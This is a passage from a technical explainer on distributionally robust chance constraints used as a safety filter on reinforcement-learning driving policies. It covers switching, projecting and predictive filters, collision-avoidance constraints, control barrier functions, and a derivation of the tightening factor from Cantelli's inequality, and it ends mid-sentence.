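# Distributionally robust chance constraints as a safety filter on a reinforcement-learning driving policy

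## What the safety filter does and the ideas it rests on

A safety filter checks each command a controller sends to a machine and changes any that would lead to danger before the machine carries them out. On an automated car, the controller may be a driving policy, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The network drives in a simulator and receives rewards for good outcomes, and a training algorithm adjusts it to increase those rewards. A distributionally robust filter allows an action proposed by the policy only if the probability of coming too close to another vehicle stays below a chosen limit. This must hold for every probability distribution in a set, because nobody knows the true distribution of what other drivers will do.

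### One control step

Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s on a motorway, 35 m behind another car driving at 28 m/s. The following steps repeat ten times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar feed a perception system, which estimates where the nearby vehicles are and how fast they are moving. A prediction module extends those estimates over the next second or two and attaches an uncertainty to them. The policy takes the estimates as input and proposes an action, such as an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² and a slight turn of the steering wheel. Control engineers call this the nominal action and the policy that proposes it the nominal policy.

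The filter receives the nominal action (acceleration and steering), the car's own state and the predictions. If the nominal action meets the safety constraint, the filter passes it unchanged to the actuators (throttle, brakes and steering motor). Otherwise, the filter searches for the closest admissible action, perhaps a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² with the same steering, and sends that instead. A step in which the filter replaces the action is called an intervention. The process repeats every tenth of a second with new measurements.

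The filter is "cascaded" because it comes after the policy and works only on the policy's output. It needs a model of how the car responds to acceleration and steering, but no access to the policy's weights, training data or reward. A developer can therefore retrain or replace the network and keep the filter. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, call safety filters a "modular certification layer".

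*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brought several schools of control under one scheme, considers an ideal filter that overrides only actions that would make a later failure unavoidable. It concludes that, with this filter, a policy designed without regard to safety can perform as well as the best policy designed with safety in mind. But nobody can compute the ideal filter for most systems of practical interest. Real filters reject some harmless actions, so separating the policy from the filter reduces speed or smoothness.

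The modularity is also limited because the policy and filter usually share a perception system. If that system misses a cyclist, neither accounts for the cyclist.

### Why a trained policy needs one

The usual way to teach an RL policy not to crash is to subtract a penalty from its reward when it does. This makes collisions rarer in training but puts no bound on them. Suppose that merging into a tight gap saves time worth 2 points of reward and raises the probability of a crash by 1 in 10,000. With a crash penalty of 1,000 points, the expected loss is 0.1, so a policy that maximises expected reward takes the gap. With a penalty of 100,000, the expected loss is 10 and the policy does not merge, but it also rejects many gaps that any competent driver would use. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) notes that punishing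 risk can produce very conservative driving and still does not guarantee that the policy is safe once training ends. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) points out that methods that constrain a policy's expected cost, instead of penalising it, do not rule out unsafe actions either.

Moreover, the 1 in 10,000 is a frequency in the simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most such work trains policies on sampled interaction without a model of the traffic, mainly using proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic. It also reports that this kind of learning needs a high-fidelity training environment. Most studies treat the car as the only learner and every other road user as part of its surroundings. If real drivers brake later or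 cut in more sharply than simulated ones, the learned trade-off is wrong and the policy has no way to correct it.

RL policies already drive real cars in narrow tasks. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a policy on a real vehicle, which swerved around an obstacle on a slippery road and kept a larger safety margin than the baseline method did. Driving in a town involves much more than one emergency manoeuvre. In *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) find that RL still faces significant challenges at urban intersections, and they name the lack of safety constraints as a source of risk.

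*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of testing to show that a policy meets the acceptance rates common in automated driving. Most dangerous situations are rare, so the training data contain few of them, and traffic changes after the data are collected. These are good reasons to add a run-time check whose logic an engineer can inspect, although developers must then justify the check's assumptions.

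### The terms, on one example

A *chance constraint* is a requirement that a condition hold with at least a stated probability. For the car on the motorway: after this action, the gap to the vehicle ahead one second from now must exceed 4 m with probability at least 99%. In symbols,

$$P(\text{gap} > 4\ \text{m}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon .$$

The *risk level* $\varepsilon$ is the largest probability of violation that the designer allows, here 1%. A worst-case constraint would instead require the gap to exceed 4 m for every behaviour of the other car within fixed bounds. That gives a stronger assurance, but if the bounds include an emergency stop at any moment, the filter will keep a very long distance from the other car.

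Calculating the probability requires a distribution for the gap, and the prediction module rarely provides a reliable one. Suppose it gives a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. If the errors are Gaussian, a gap of 4 m or less is three standard deviations below the mean and has a probability of about 0.13%, so the action passes easily. Suppose instead that a driver brakes in one case out of ten, leaving a gap of exactly 4 m, and otherwise holds speed, leaving about 10.7 m. The mean and standard deviation are the same, but the probability of violation is 10%.

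A distributionally robust filter addresses this by requiring the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in an *ambiguity set*. In the example, the set could contain every distribution of the gap with mean 10 m and standard deviation 2 m. The braking driver's gap distribution is in this set, so the filter rejects the action. Sets defined by a mean and a spread are called moment-based. Another common choice, the Wasserstein ball, contains all distributions within a certain distance of the recorded samples. The set can also change size, as in *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025), a controller for automated cars that is more cautious when its perception network is less confident.

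When several quantities are uncertain, a *covariance* matrix describes how much each one varies around its mean and also how their errors are related, which standard deviations alone don't show. For example, a driver who starts a lane change may also slow down, so an error in the car's predicted sideways position tends to come with an error in its predicted forward position. The uncertainty ellipses drawn around vehicles in planning diagrams represent covariance matrices.

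A *second-order cone constraint*, finally, is a limit on the length of a vector, where the limit itself may change linearly with the decision:

$$\lVert A u + b \rVert \le c^{\top} u + d .$$

Here $u$ is the decision (acceleration and steering), and $A$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are known numbers. The name comes from the simplest case, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2} \le t$, whose solutions fill a cone. The left side can stand for the spread of the predicted gap, multiplied by a safety factor, and the right side for the room that the mean prediction leaves, which harder braking increases. Under suitable assumptions, a chance constraint over a moment-based ambiguity set can be rewritten in exactly this form. The constraint is convex (a straight line between two permitted actions passes only through permitted actions), and standard solvers find the best action in convex problems reliably and fast.

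### Robust constraints, robust training and distributional RL

Three research programmes have "distribution" in their names and turn up in the same searches. They do different jobs.

A safety filter applies a distributionally robust constraint while the car drives, to decide on a single action. The constraint's ambiguity set contains distributions of other vehicles' motion over the next few moments, or of prediction error.

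Distributionally robust training acts before the car drives. Here the set contains possible versions of the training environment, and the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best expected return in the least favourable version:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{return under } \pi] .$$

The resulting policy's performance drops less when traffic differs from the simulator. But the policy still maximises an average, and there is no separate module to block a particular action. He, Huang and Lv (2023) took the same approach, with a robust RL method for driving decisions that deals with adversarial attacks and aims at safety guarantees.

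Distributional RL has no ambiguity set. It estimates the whole distribution of an action's returns rather than only the average, so a designer can prefer an action with a decent worst tenth over one with a better mean, but the distribution still comes from one training environment. In 2021, Kamran and colleagues used distributional RL to obtain a family of more and less cautious policies from a single network, for merging and crossing at intersections with blocked views. The safety assurance came from a separate check with no mathematical connection to distributional RL. For this check, they assumed that a hidden car was approaching at top speed from the nearest point out of sight, and that measurements of visible cars were off by three standard deviations. The check allowed an action only if the automated car could afterwards still stop short of the crossing or clear it in time.

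Even within the first programme, papers use the term "distributionally robust" loosely. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) applies it to a data-driven controller for obstacle avoidance, but the controller guards against the worst case under a distribution inferred from samples, not against the worst distribution in a set. To find out what a guarantee covers, a reader therefore has to check whether the paper defines such a set and what it contains.

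### Switching, projecting and predictive filters

Filters differ in how they judge an action and in what they do when they reject it. Three types dominate.

A switching filter outputs either the nominal action or the action of a backup controller, such as one that brakes in lane. Model predictive shielding, a well-known scheme, simulates the policy acting for one control interval and the backup controller then taking over. If the simulated car stays clear of obstacles and ends in a state that is safe to remain in, such as standing still, the policy may act. Otherwise the backup acts at once. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare this with a scheme called gatekeeper, which searches for the latest moment at which the switch would still work. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in every state where shielding does, and possibly in more. They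 also show that filters of this kind can be needlessly cautious, because they test whether the backup manoeuvre is feasible and may intervene even when the policy would have stayed safe by itself. Another long-standing complaint about switching is chattering, in which the backup pulls the car back from the edge of the safe region, the policy steers towards the edge again, and the commands keep switching back and forth.

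*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) changes the switch for automated vehicles so that the learned layer can replan first. The safety layer sends the learned layer verified obstacle positions and applies the fallback action only if that does not help.

A projecting filter returns the closest admissible action instead of a prefabricated one. With $u_{\text{nom}}$ for the nominal action, it solves

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety constraints on } u .$$

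When the nominal action is admissible, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. The constraints often come from a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative where the state is safe. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as $h$ approaches zero, so the correction sets in gradually. A filter of this kind in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) kept an undertrained RL policy from hitting the road boundaries in all four test scenarios. Finding a valid $h$ is the hard part, because it must also rule out states that are free of collision now but lead to an unavoidable one. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m away will hit it if it can brake at no more than 5 m/s², because it needs 40 m to stop.

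A predictive filter handles this by planning ahead. At every step it computes a short trajectory that satisfies all constraints over a horizon, usually ends in a safe state, and starts with an action as close as possible to the nominal one. The car executes that first action, and the filter plans again. This takes more computation, and a filter that follows a single reference trajectory can get stuck. Jun and Joa tested this in parking scenes where a wall blocked the policy's preferred route. A predictive filter that followed only that route stayed safe but stopped in front of the wall, while their filter, which used all four of the policy's candidate routes, switched to another.

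These types overlap, and one can use them in sequence. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) put a predictive filter in front of a barrier-function filter on legged robots. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two learned variants. One hands control to a recovery policy when a neural network estimates too high a risk of future violations, and the other adjusts the action slightly at each step until the estimated cost falls below a threshold. Hsu and colleagues warn that a neural network used as the monitor has no guarantee of its own, which brings back part of the original problem.

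A distributionally robust chance constraint, defined over an ambiguity set, can serve as the constraint in a projecting filter or at each step of a predictive filter's horizon. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) builds on the gatekeeper idea to give probabilistic safety certificates when the distribution is uncertain. Its motivation is that many existing filters become unsafe or overly conservative when the true distribution differs from the assumed one.

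Researchers disagree about whether a car should rely on probabilities. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump does little harm, but are wary of them in driving because a system can fail every time in some rare situation and still count as statistically safe. An ambiguity set addresses only part of this objection. It protects against errors in the assumed shape of the distribution, but as long as $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the constraint permits some failures even when every assumption is true.

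### The history of the parts

Three lines of work supplied the parts, and the results before 2025 are by now history.

Chance-constrained optimisation is the oldest of these ideas. Operations researchers introduced it in the late 1950s for planning under uncertain demand, and later work replaced the single known distribution with a set of possible distributions, called an ambiguity set. Chance-constrained optimisation reached learned controllers through model predictive control, which plans over a short horizon and replans at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) placed such a planner behind an RL policy as a "safety guide". It assumed Gaussian uncertainty, divided the permitted risk equally among the constraints, and obtained a second-order cone constraint for each. Later work replaced the Gaussian assumption with an ambiguity set.

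Shields and safety layers came from RL, where researchers worried that an agent would try dangerous actions while exploring. Wang describes two kinds of shield in this literature. Pre-emptive shields remove unsafe options before the agent chooses, and post-posed shields correct the choice afterwards. A cascaded filter is a post-posed shield. Removing options works well when there are only a few, such as "keep lane" and "change lane". For continuous steering and acceleration, it can be intractable to compute the whole safe region and build it into the agent, so Wang corrected the proposed action with the least-change projection, using worst-case assumptions about the other vehicles.

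Predictive safety filters came from control engineering. Hsu and colleagues credit Wabersich and co-workers with the first ones that used tube-based planning, in which the planner keeps a band of possible deviations around the trajectory clear of obstacles. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) then added guarantees that the filtered system is also stable, and demonstrated them on a driver-assistance task.

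These lines of research had already been combined before 2025, outside road traffic. Nguyen and Choi's *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems* (2023) describes nearly the same arrangement for regulating voltage in a power grid. Its filter can follow any deep RL agent and makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies distributionally robust chance constraints. *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) does much the same for mobile robots, with a Wasserstein ball around sampled uncertainty and a nominal controller in place of the learned policy. On the road, DRO-EDL-MPC and DRCC-LPVMPC build the robust constraint into the planner that drives the car, so they have no separate RL policy to correct.

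## Writing collision avoidance as a constraint on the action

A safety filter can only test an action against an inequality, so an engineer has to write "do not hit that car" as an inequality in acceleration and steering. The engineer predicts where both vehicles will be, draws a straight line between them, and requires enough room across that line.

### From the action to the gap

Engineers call the automated car the ego vehicle. If it starts at position $p_0$ with velocity $v_0$ and holds an acceleration $u$ for $T$ seconds, it ends up at

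$$p_e(u) = p_0 + v_0 T + \tfrac{1}{2}T^2 u .$$

Each of these vectors has one component along the road and one across it. A real car can accelerate sideways only by steering, and its position is a nonlinear function of the steering angle. The usual remedy is to compute the path for the nominal action and treat the effect of small changes to that action as linear. *Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Predictions using Model Predictive Control* (Nair, Tseng and Borrelli, 2022) does this by linearising a bicycle model, which merges the left and right wheels, around a reference path. In both cases the prediction has the form $p_e(u) = c + Bu$, where $c$ is a constant and the matrix $B$ gives the metres of displacement per unit of action. The linear approximation is good for small corrections and worse for an emergency swerve.

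The other vehicle's position at the same moment, $p_o$, comes from the prediction module. It is a random vector.

Now draw a line between the two vehicles, and let $n$ be the vector of length one that is perpendicular to the line and points from the other vehicle towards the ego car. The distance between the two centres, measured along $n$, must be at least $d(n)$, which is the room that the two bodies take up in that direction plus a minimum clearance:

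$$n^{\top}\big(c + Bu - p_o\big) \ \ge\ d(n) .$$

Collecting the action on one side gives

$$n^{\top}B\,u \ \ge\ d(n) - n^{\top}c + \underbrace{n^{\top}p_o}_{\text{random}} .$$

The filter chooses $u$, and the normal $n$ and the matrix $B$ are known. The constant $c$ is also random if the ego car's position or speed is uncertain, and so is $d(n)$ if the other vehicle's heading is uncertain. Because the right side is random, a given action satisfies the inequality in some outcomes and violates it in others. For a moment-based ambiguity set, the chance constraint adds a safety margin to the mean of the right side.

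Suppose the gap on the motorway has shrunk to 12 m, with the ego car still at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 28 m/s. Both are 4.8 m long and the minimum clearance is 4 m, so the centres are 16.8 m apart and $d(n)$ is 8.8 m. The normal points backwards along the road. If the ego car holds acceleration $a$ for two seconds and the other car holds $a_o$, the inequality is

$$16.8 - 4 - 2a + 2a_o \ \ge\ 8.8, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a \le 2 + a_o .$$

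The policy's proposed acceleration of 0.8 m/s² is safe if the car ahead brakes no harder than 1.2 m/s². To stay safe if that car brakes at 2.5 m/s², the ego car must slow down at 0.5 m/s².

### What a straight line gives up

The free space around a vehicle is not convex. A spot to its left and a spot to its right are both free, but the point halfway between them is inside the vehicle. Solvers for convex problems require a space without such holes. Nair and colleagues describe collision avoidance between general shapes as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

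A half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line, is convex. If the whole obstacle lies on the other side, every position in the half-plane is free of it, but the constraint also rules out the free space beyond the line. Any two convex shapes that do not touch can be separated by a line, so this loss comes from fixing the line before the filter has worked out where the car should go.

Overtaking shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the ego car approaches a lorry from behind at 30 m/s, the lorry is driving at 22 m/s, the left lane is empty, and the policy starts to change lanes. If the normal points along the road, the inequality has no sideways term, so steering left does nothing to satisfy it. The gap keeps shrinking, and the filter brakes a car that could have passed. If the normal points left, the car can pass at any speed, but the inequality requires it to be in the left lane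 already. That is impossible for the first second or two, so the normal has to turn during the manoeuvre.

Safaoui and Summers (2023), in *Distributionally Robust CVaR-Based Safety Filtering for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments*, compute a separate half-plane for each obstacle at each future time step. In their worked example, the normal lies along the line from the obstacle to the ego robot's planned position. If the normals are chosen this way at every step, the half-planes rotate as the plan swings left.

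This works when the module in front of the filter supplies a whole trajectory. A driving policy that outputs a single action does not, so the filter must either simulate the policy forward or solve the problem once for each option (behind, left, right) and keep the answer with the smallest correction. The second approach requires solving three small problems for one other vehicle, but with five vehicles there are 3^5 = 243 combinations.

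### Circles, ellipses and polygons

The term $d(n)$ depends on how the filter represents the vehicles' bodies. For two parallel cars, each 4.8 m long and 1.9 m wide, the required distance between their centres, excluding clearance, is as follows.

| Shape drawn around each car | Side by side | Nose to tail | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 5.16 m | 5.16 m | 1 |
| Three circles in a row | 2.48 m | 5.68 m | 9 |
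| Smallest ellipse | 2.69 m | 6.79 m | 1 |
| Rectangle | 1.90 m | 4.80 m | 1 |

A single circle is useless on a motorway because two cars in neighbouring lanes, with centres 3.75 m apart, would count as colliding. Three circles or an ellipse allow passing but waste more than half a metre of width, and the ellipse also adds a metre at each end of the car.

When the normal $n$ is fixed in advance, the rectangle takes no more computation than the circle. For two cars parallel to the road, $d(n)$ is the length times the lengthwise component of $n$, plus the width times the sideways component of $n$, plus the clearance. The circle's only advantage is that its extent doesn't depend on the car's heading. If the other car's heading is off by 5°, its rectangle reaches 21 cm further to the side, and a filter that uses rectangles must allow for this.

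Rectangles become expensive when the optimiser also has to find the best line. A standard method for this is Optimization-Based Collision Avoidance (OBCA). Describe the ego vehicle as the set of points $p$ with $A_v p \le b_v$, one row for each edge, and the other vehicle as $A_o p \le b_o$. The two are at least $d_{\min}$ apart exactly when there are non-negative weights $\mu$ and $\lambda$, one for each edge, such that

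$$-b_v^{\top}\mu - b_o^{\top}\lambda \ge d_{\min}, \qquad A_v^{\top}\mu + A_o^{\top}\lambda = 0, \qquad \lVert A_o^{\top}\lambda\rVert \le 1 .$$

The weights combine the directions of the edges into one vector, $A_o^{\top}\lambda$, which is the normal of a separating line. The first condition requires the strip between the vehicles to be wide enough. The solver can tilt the line while it adjusts the action, without integer variables for left and right. But the weights multiply the vehicle's position, which depends on the action, and this product of two unknowns makes the problem non-convex again. Nair and colleagues linearise the product around the previous solution to recover a convex problem. They acknowledge that the result is not a strict inner approximation, so an action that satisfies the linearised constraint could still violate the original one.

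In a simulated left turn across an oncoming car, their rectangles allowed a tighter turn than an earlier controller that used a circle for the ego car, an ellipse for the other car and a fixed line. They show this in plotted trajectories but do not quantify the difference.

*U-OBCA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends OBCA to uncertain positions and headings. It requires a single set of weights to work with high probability, although in principle the best separating line differs from one outcome to the next. This requirement is stricter than letting the weights vary with the outcome, but it leads to constraints that a standard nonlinear solver can handle. In 100 random simulated corridors, a wheelchair using U-OBCA reached its goal 97% of the time, against 82–84% for four of the planners that draw ellipses around everything. Plain OBCA, which uses the exact shapes but ignores uncertainty,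 succeeded in 35% of the corridors.

The experiments also included a real wheelchair. In a bicycle lane 2.5 m wide, every method succeeded in all ten runs, but U-OBCA took 32 seconds on average and the others took 40 to 42. The clearest difference was in parking a wheelchair 0.6 m wide in a 1.1 m space between two obstacles, where U-OBCA succeeded in all ten runs and the ellipse-based planners in none. This is unsurprising, because even the smallest ellipses would widen the wheelchair to 0.85 m and narrow the space to 0.89 m, before any allowance for uncertainty.

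These are large gains in tight spaces at walking pace. They are weak evidence about motorways, where a wasted half-metre seldom decides whether a manoeuvre is possible. The comparison also did not include several covering circles, which are slimmer than an ellipse and might have done better. The extra computing time also matters for a filter that runs ten times a second. U-OBCA needed 0.11 s per plan in the simulated corridors and 0.56 s in the real one, where localisation ran on the same computer.

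Polygons are more useful on the road when vehicles are long. Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, plan for lorries with trailers, about 18 m long. One circle around such a lorry would cover almost five lanes. A single convex polygon also fits badly because the lorry bends at the hitch, so they use one polygon for the tractor and another for the trailer. Between two lorries, they constrain the smallest distance over the four pairs of polygons.

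Each controller attempted 100 simulated lane changes into a gap in slow, dense traffic. The "tight" controllers succeeded 77–81% of the time and never collided. A version that guarded against every possible decision of the other driver succeeded 69% of the time, and versions with a looser approximation of the chance constraint succeeded 71–76% of the time. All of these used the same polygons, so the improvement comes from how the controllers treat probability. The experiment did not compare polygons with circles or ellipses. The smaller differences deserve little weight, because two of the seven controllers have success and timeout rates that add up to more than 100%.

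### Constraining the present instant with a barrier function

The inequality in the motorway example looked two seconds ahead. A control barrier function constrains the action through what is happening now. With a half-plane, the natural choice is the room that is left,

$$h = n^{\top}(p_e - p_o) - d(n) ,$$

and the basic condition is $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, where the dot means the rate of change. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the room may shrink at a rate of at most half its current size per second.

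For a car, the action cannot affect whether this condition holds at the current instant, so the filter has nothing to adjust. The room changes at the relative speed of the two vehicles, which does not depend on their current acceleration. The action has to be integrated once to change the car's speed and twice to change its position. Braking at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second leaves the car only 3 cm behind where it would have been without braking.

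A higher-order barrier solves this by differentiating again. Wang, Bahreinian and Tron (2020), in *Chance Constraint Robust Control with Control Barrier Functions*, set out the construction. Define a second function $\psi = \dot h + \alpha_1 h$, which is non-negative as long as the basic condition holds, and limit how fast this function may fall: $\dot\psi \ge -\alpha_2\psi$. Written out,

$$\ddot h + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\dot h + \alpha_1\alpha_2\,h \ \ge\ 0 .$$

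The term $\ddot h$ is the relative acceleration, so the action reappears in the constraint and enters linearly. In the motorway example, $h$ is 8 m, $\dot h$ is −2 m/s and $\ddot h$ is $a_o - a$. With both coefficients at 0.5 the constraint is $a \le a_o$, and with both at 1 it is $a \le a_o + 4$. The constraint over two seconds gave $a \le a_o + 2$. The coefficients therefore determine how cautious the filter is before anyone chooses a risk level.

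The random quantities are now the other car's present acceleration and the errors in the measured gap and speeds. Wang, Bahreinian and Tron impose this inequality as a chance constraint for a robot that measures its own state with noise. Their proof that the robot almost surely stays in the safe region requires the permitted probability of violation to fall to zero at the region's edge, so a constant $\varepsilon$ of 1% does not meet the condition. They note that this condition places strong demands on the sensors.

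A barrier constraint takes little computation because it needs only one inequality per neighbouring vehicle and no long prediction. However, the formula ignores the limit on braking. Suppose the ego car drives at 30 m/s towards stationary traffic, with 60 m of room left beyond the clearance. With both coefficients at 1, the constraint becomes $a \le 0$, so the car may hold its speed. But at a maximum braking rate of 6 m/s², it needs 75 m to stop, so the collision is already unavoidable.

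Lower coefficients fix this but shrink the permitted region. At 0.2, the constraint never requires braking harder than 6 m/s² from a car that starts inside the region at 30 m/s or less, but at 30 m/s the region begins 150 m from the obstacle, twice the stopping distance. A better fix is to subtract the stopping distance from $h$. This makes $h$ depend on speed, so the acceleration appears after one differentiation, and the filter requires full braking only when the distance to the obstacle has shrunk to the stopping distance.

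### Constraining a whole horizon

A filter that plans several steps ahead needs no special treatment for the two integrations. If each step lasts $\Delta t$ and $u_j$ is the acceleration in step $j$, the position after $k$ steps is

$$p_k = p_0 + k\,\Delta t\, v_0 + \Delta t^2 \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(k - j - \tfrac12\big)\,u_j ,$$

and the filter applies a half-plane constraint to each $p_k$. Safaoui and Summers use ten steps of 0.2 s. An extra 1 m/s² in the first step moves the robot 2 cm by the end of that step and 38 cm by the end of the horizon, so early actions have a visible effect on later constraints. The filter can also discover that braking gently now avoids braking hard later, which a constraint on the present instant cannot represent.

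This requires more computation and a prediction of the other vehicles at every step, which usually becomes less certain further ahead. Three obstacles and ten steps give 30 half-planes, and Safaoui and Summers report that a call to their filter takes 7 ms on average in such a scene. The method of Nair and colleagues, which also searches for the separating lines, took 33 to 54 ms on average with two other vehicles and twelve steps. Both would fit into a control step of 100 ms, at least on the computers used in those tests.

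A long horizon can also make the car too cautious. If the filter commits to one fixed sequence of actions, that sequence has to be safe whether the other driver brakes or accelerates, even though the ego car will see which happened half a second later. Nair and colleagues therefore optimise rules that make later actions depend on where the other vehicles turn out to be. Börve and colleagues use a tree of the other driver's possible decisions, with a separate plan for each branch. The full tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for the lane change they allowed branching at only three points.

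Horizon constraints can miss collisions too, because they apply only at separate moments. Two cars approaching each other at 25 m/s each close 10 m, about two car lengths, in 0.2 s. If the filter picks a new normal at every step, the plan can place the oncoming car in front at one step and behind at the next, with a collision in between. The risk limit also usually applies to each step, not to the whole run. In a simulated parking manoeuvre, Wang and colleagues limited the risk to 1% for each obstacle at each of 100 steps, and 2.9% of the runs contained a collision.

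The most serious omission is what happens after the last step. At 30 m/s, a two-second horizon covers 60 m. If stationary traffic is 70 m ahead, a plan that holds its speed satisfies every constraint and ends with 10 m to spare, but the car needed 75 m and five seconds to stop. The designer must therefore either extend the horizon to five seconds or impose the safe final state that predictive filters usually require. The barrier function that includes the stopping distance can define that state, so that the horizon covers the next few seconds and the barrier function covers everything later.

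## Turning the chance constraint into a second-order cone constraint

For the car driving 12 m behind another on the motorway, collision avoidance over two seconds reduced to $a \le 2 + a_o$, where $a$ is the ego car's acceleration and $a_o$ the acceleration of the car ahead. The chance constraint requires this inequality to hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ under every distribution of $a_o$ in the ambiguity set. A moment-based set contains infinitely many distributions, so a solver can't check them one by one, but the highest probability of violation within the set has a simple formula. With that formula, the chance constraint becomes one ordinary inequality, which requires the original to hold at the mean of $a_o$ with a margin of a fixed number of standard deviations.

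### One random number

Take a random quantity $Z$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a level $t > 0$. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that $Z$ reaches this level:

$$P(Z \ge t)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2} .$$

The proof needs only Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity $Y$ reaches a level $y$ with probability at most $\mathbb{E}[Y]/y$, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above $\mathbb{E}[Y]$. Now choose any shift $s \ge 0$. Whenever $Z \ge t$, it is also true that $(Z+s)^2 \ge (t+s)^2$, so

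$$P(Z \ge t)\ \le\ P\big((Z+s)^2 \ge (t+s)^2\big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Z+s)^2]}{(t+s)^2}\ =\ \frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{(t+s)^2} .$$

This inequality holds for every shift $s$, and its right side is smallest at $s = \sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. *Cantelli's inequality*, a page of online mathematics notes, gives the proof with this shift. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Cantelli_Inequality* has a machine-checked version, including the final algebra.

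Without the shift, the same argument gives the bound $\sigma^2/t^2$, which is Chebyshev's inequality. It bounds the probability of deviations in both directions together, but only one direction matters here, because a lead car that unexpectedly speeds up does not endanger the car behind it.

To turn the inequality into a safety margin, set its right side equal to the risk level and solve for $t$:

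$$t = \kappa(\varepsilon)\,\sigma, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} .$$

The tightening factor $\kappa(\varepsilon)$ is the number of standard deviations the filter must allow for. At a risk level of 1% it is $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95. Chebyshev's inequality would give 10, and assuming a Gaussian distribution would give 2.33.

No smaller factor would work, even though this one is more than four times the Gaussian factor. In the proof, Markov's inequality is exact when $(Z+s)^2$ takes only the values 0 and $(t+s)^2$, which means that $Z$ is always either $-\sigma^2/t$ or $t$. Pinelis (2010), in *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli*, writes this case in units of the standard deviation. A variable that takes the value $b$ with probability $1/(1+b^2)$, and $-1/b$ otherwise, has mean 0 and variance 1 and meets Cantelli's bound exactly. Such a variable almost always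 stays very close to its mean but on rare occasions goes far above it.

### The driver who brakes once in a hundred times

Some drivers behave like the worst-case distribution. For example, a lead car might brake at 8 m/s² with probability 0.01 and otherwise hold its speed. Its acceleration has mean $-0.01 \times 8 = -0.08$ m/s² and variance $0.01 \times 64 - 0.08^2 = 0.634$, so the standard deviation is 0.796 m/s². The braking value lies $(8 - 0.08)/0.796 = 9.95$ standard deviations below the mean, which is exactly the tightening factor for a 1% violation probability.

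We can compare two filters that are given only these two moments and set $\varepsilon$ to 1%. One uses the robust factor, and the other assumes a Gaussian distribution.

| | Robust | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking of the lead car that the filter allows for | 8.0 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |
| Highest acceleration permitted 12 m behind | −6.0 m/s² | 0.07 m/s² |
| Gap at which the ego car may hold its speed | 24 m | 11.9 m |
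| Highest probability of violation for any distribution with these moments | 1% | 15.6% |

The Gaussian filter stays within its 1% limit behind this driver, because he brakes exactly 1% of the time and the chance constraint allows violations with 1% probability. An engineer who knew his full distribution could meet the constraint with $a \le 2$, which makes no allowance for braking.

The robust filter can't use this, because drivers with the same mean and standard deviation can brake differently. One such driver brakes at 7.96 m/s² with probability 1.01%, so any filter that allows for less than 7.96 m/s² of braking exceeds the permitted risk behind that driver. Another brakes at 1.95 m/s² in 15% of cases and otherwise accelerates at 0.26 m/s². Behind this second driver, the Gaussian filter has 15 times the permitted risk, although each violation is slight.

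The robust margin is therefore the smallest one that the available information can justify, but at 12 m it still makes the ego car brake at 6 m/s² behind a driver who does nothing unusual 99 times out of 100. Some of this caution comes from holding one acceleration for two seconds rather than from the unknown distribution.

### From one number to a random vector

On the road the uncertain quantity is usually a vector $\xi$, which may contain the other vehicle's lengthwise and sideways position and the ego car's own measurement errors. It has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A half-plane constraint involves only one weighted sum of these components, $a^{\top}\xi \le b$, where the vector $a$ contains the weights (no longer an acceleration). The sum is a single random number with mean $a^{\top}\mu$ and variance $a^{\top}\Sigma a$, so Cantelli's inequality applies to it with $t = b - a^{\top}\mu$.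 The chance constraint is certain to hold if

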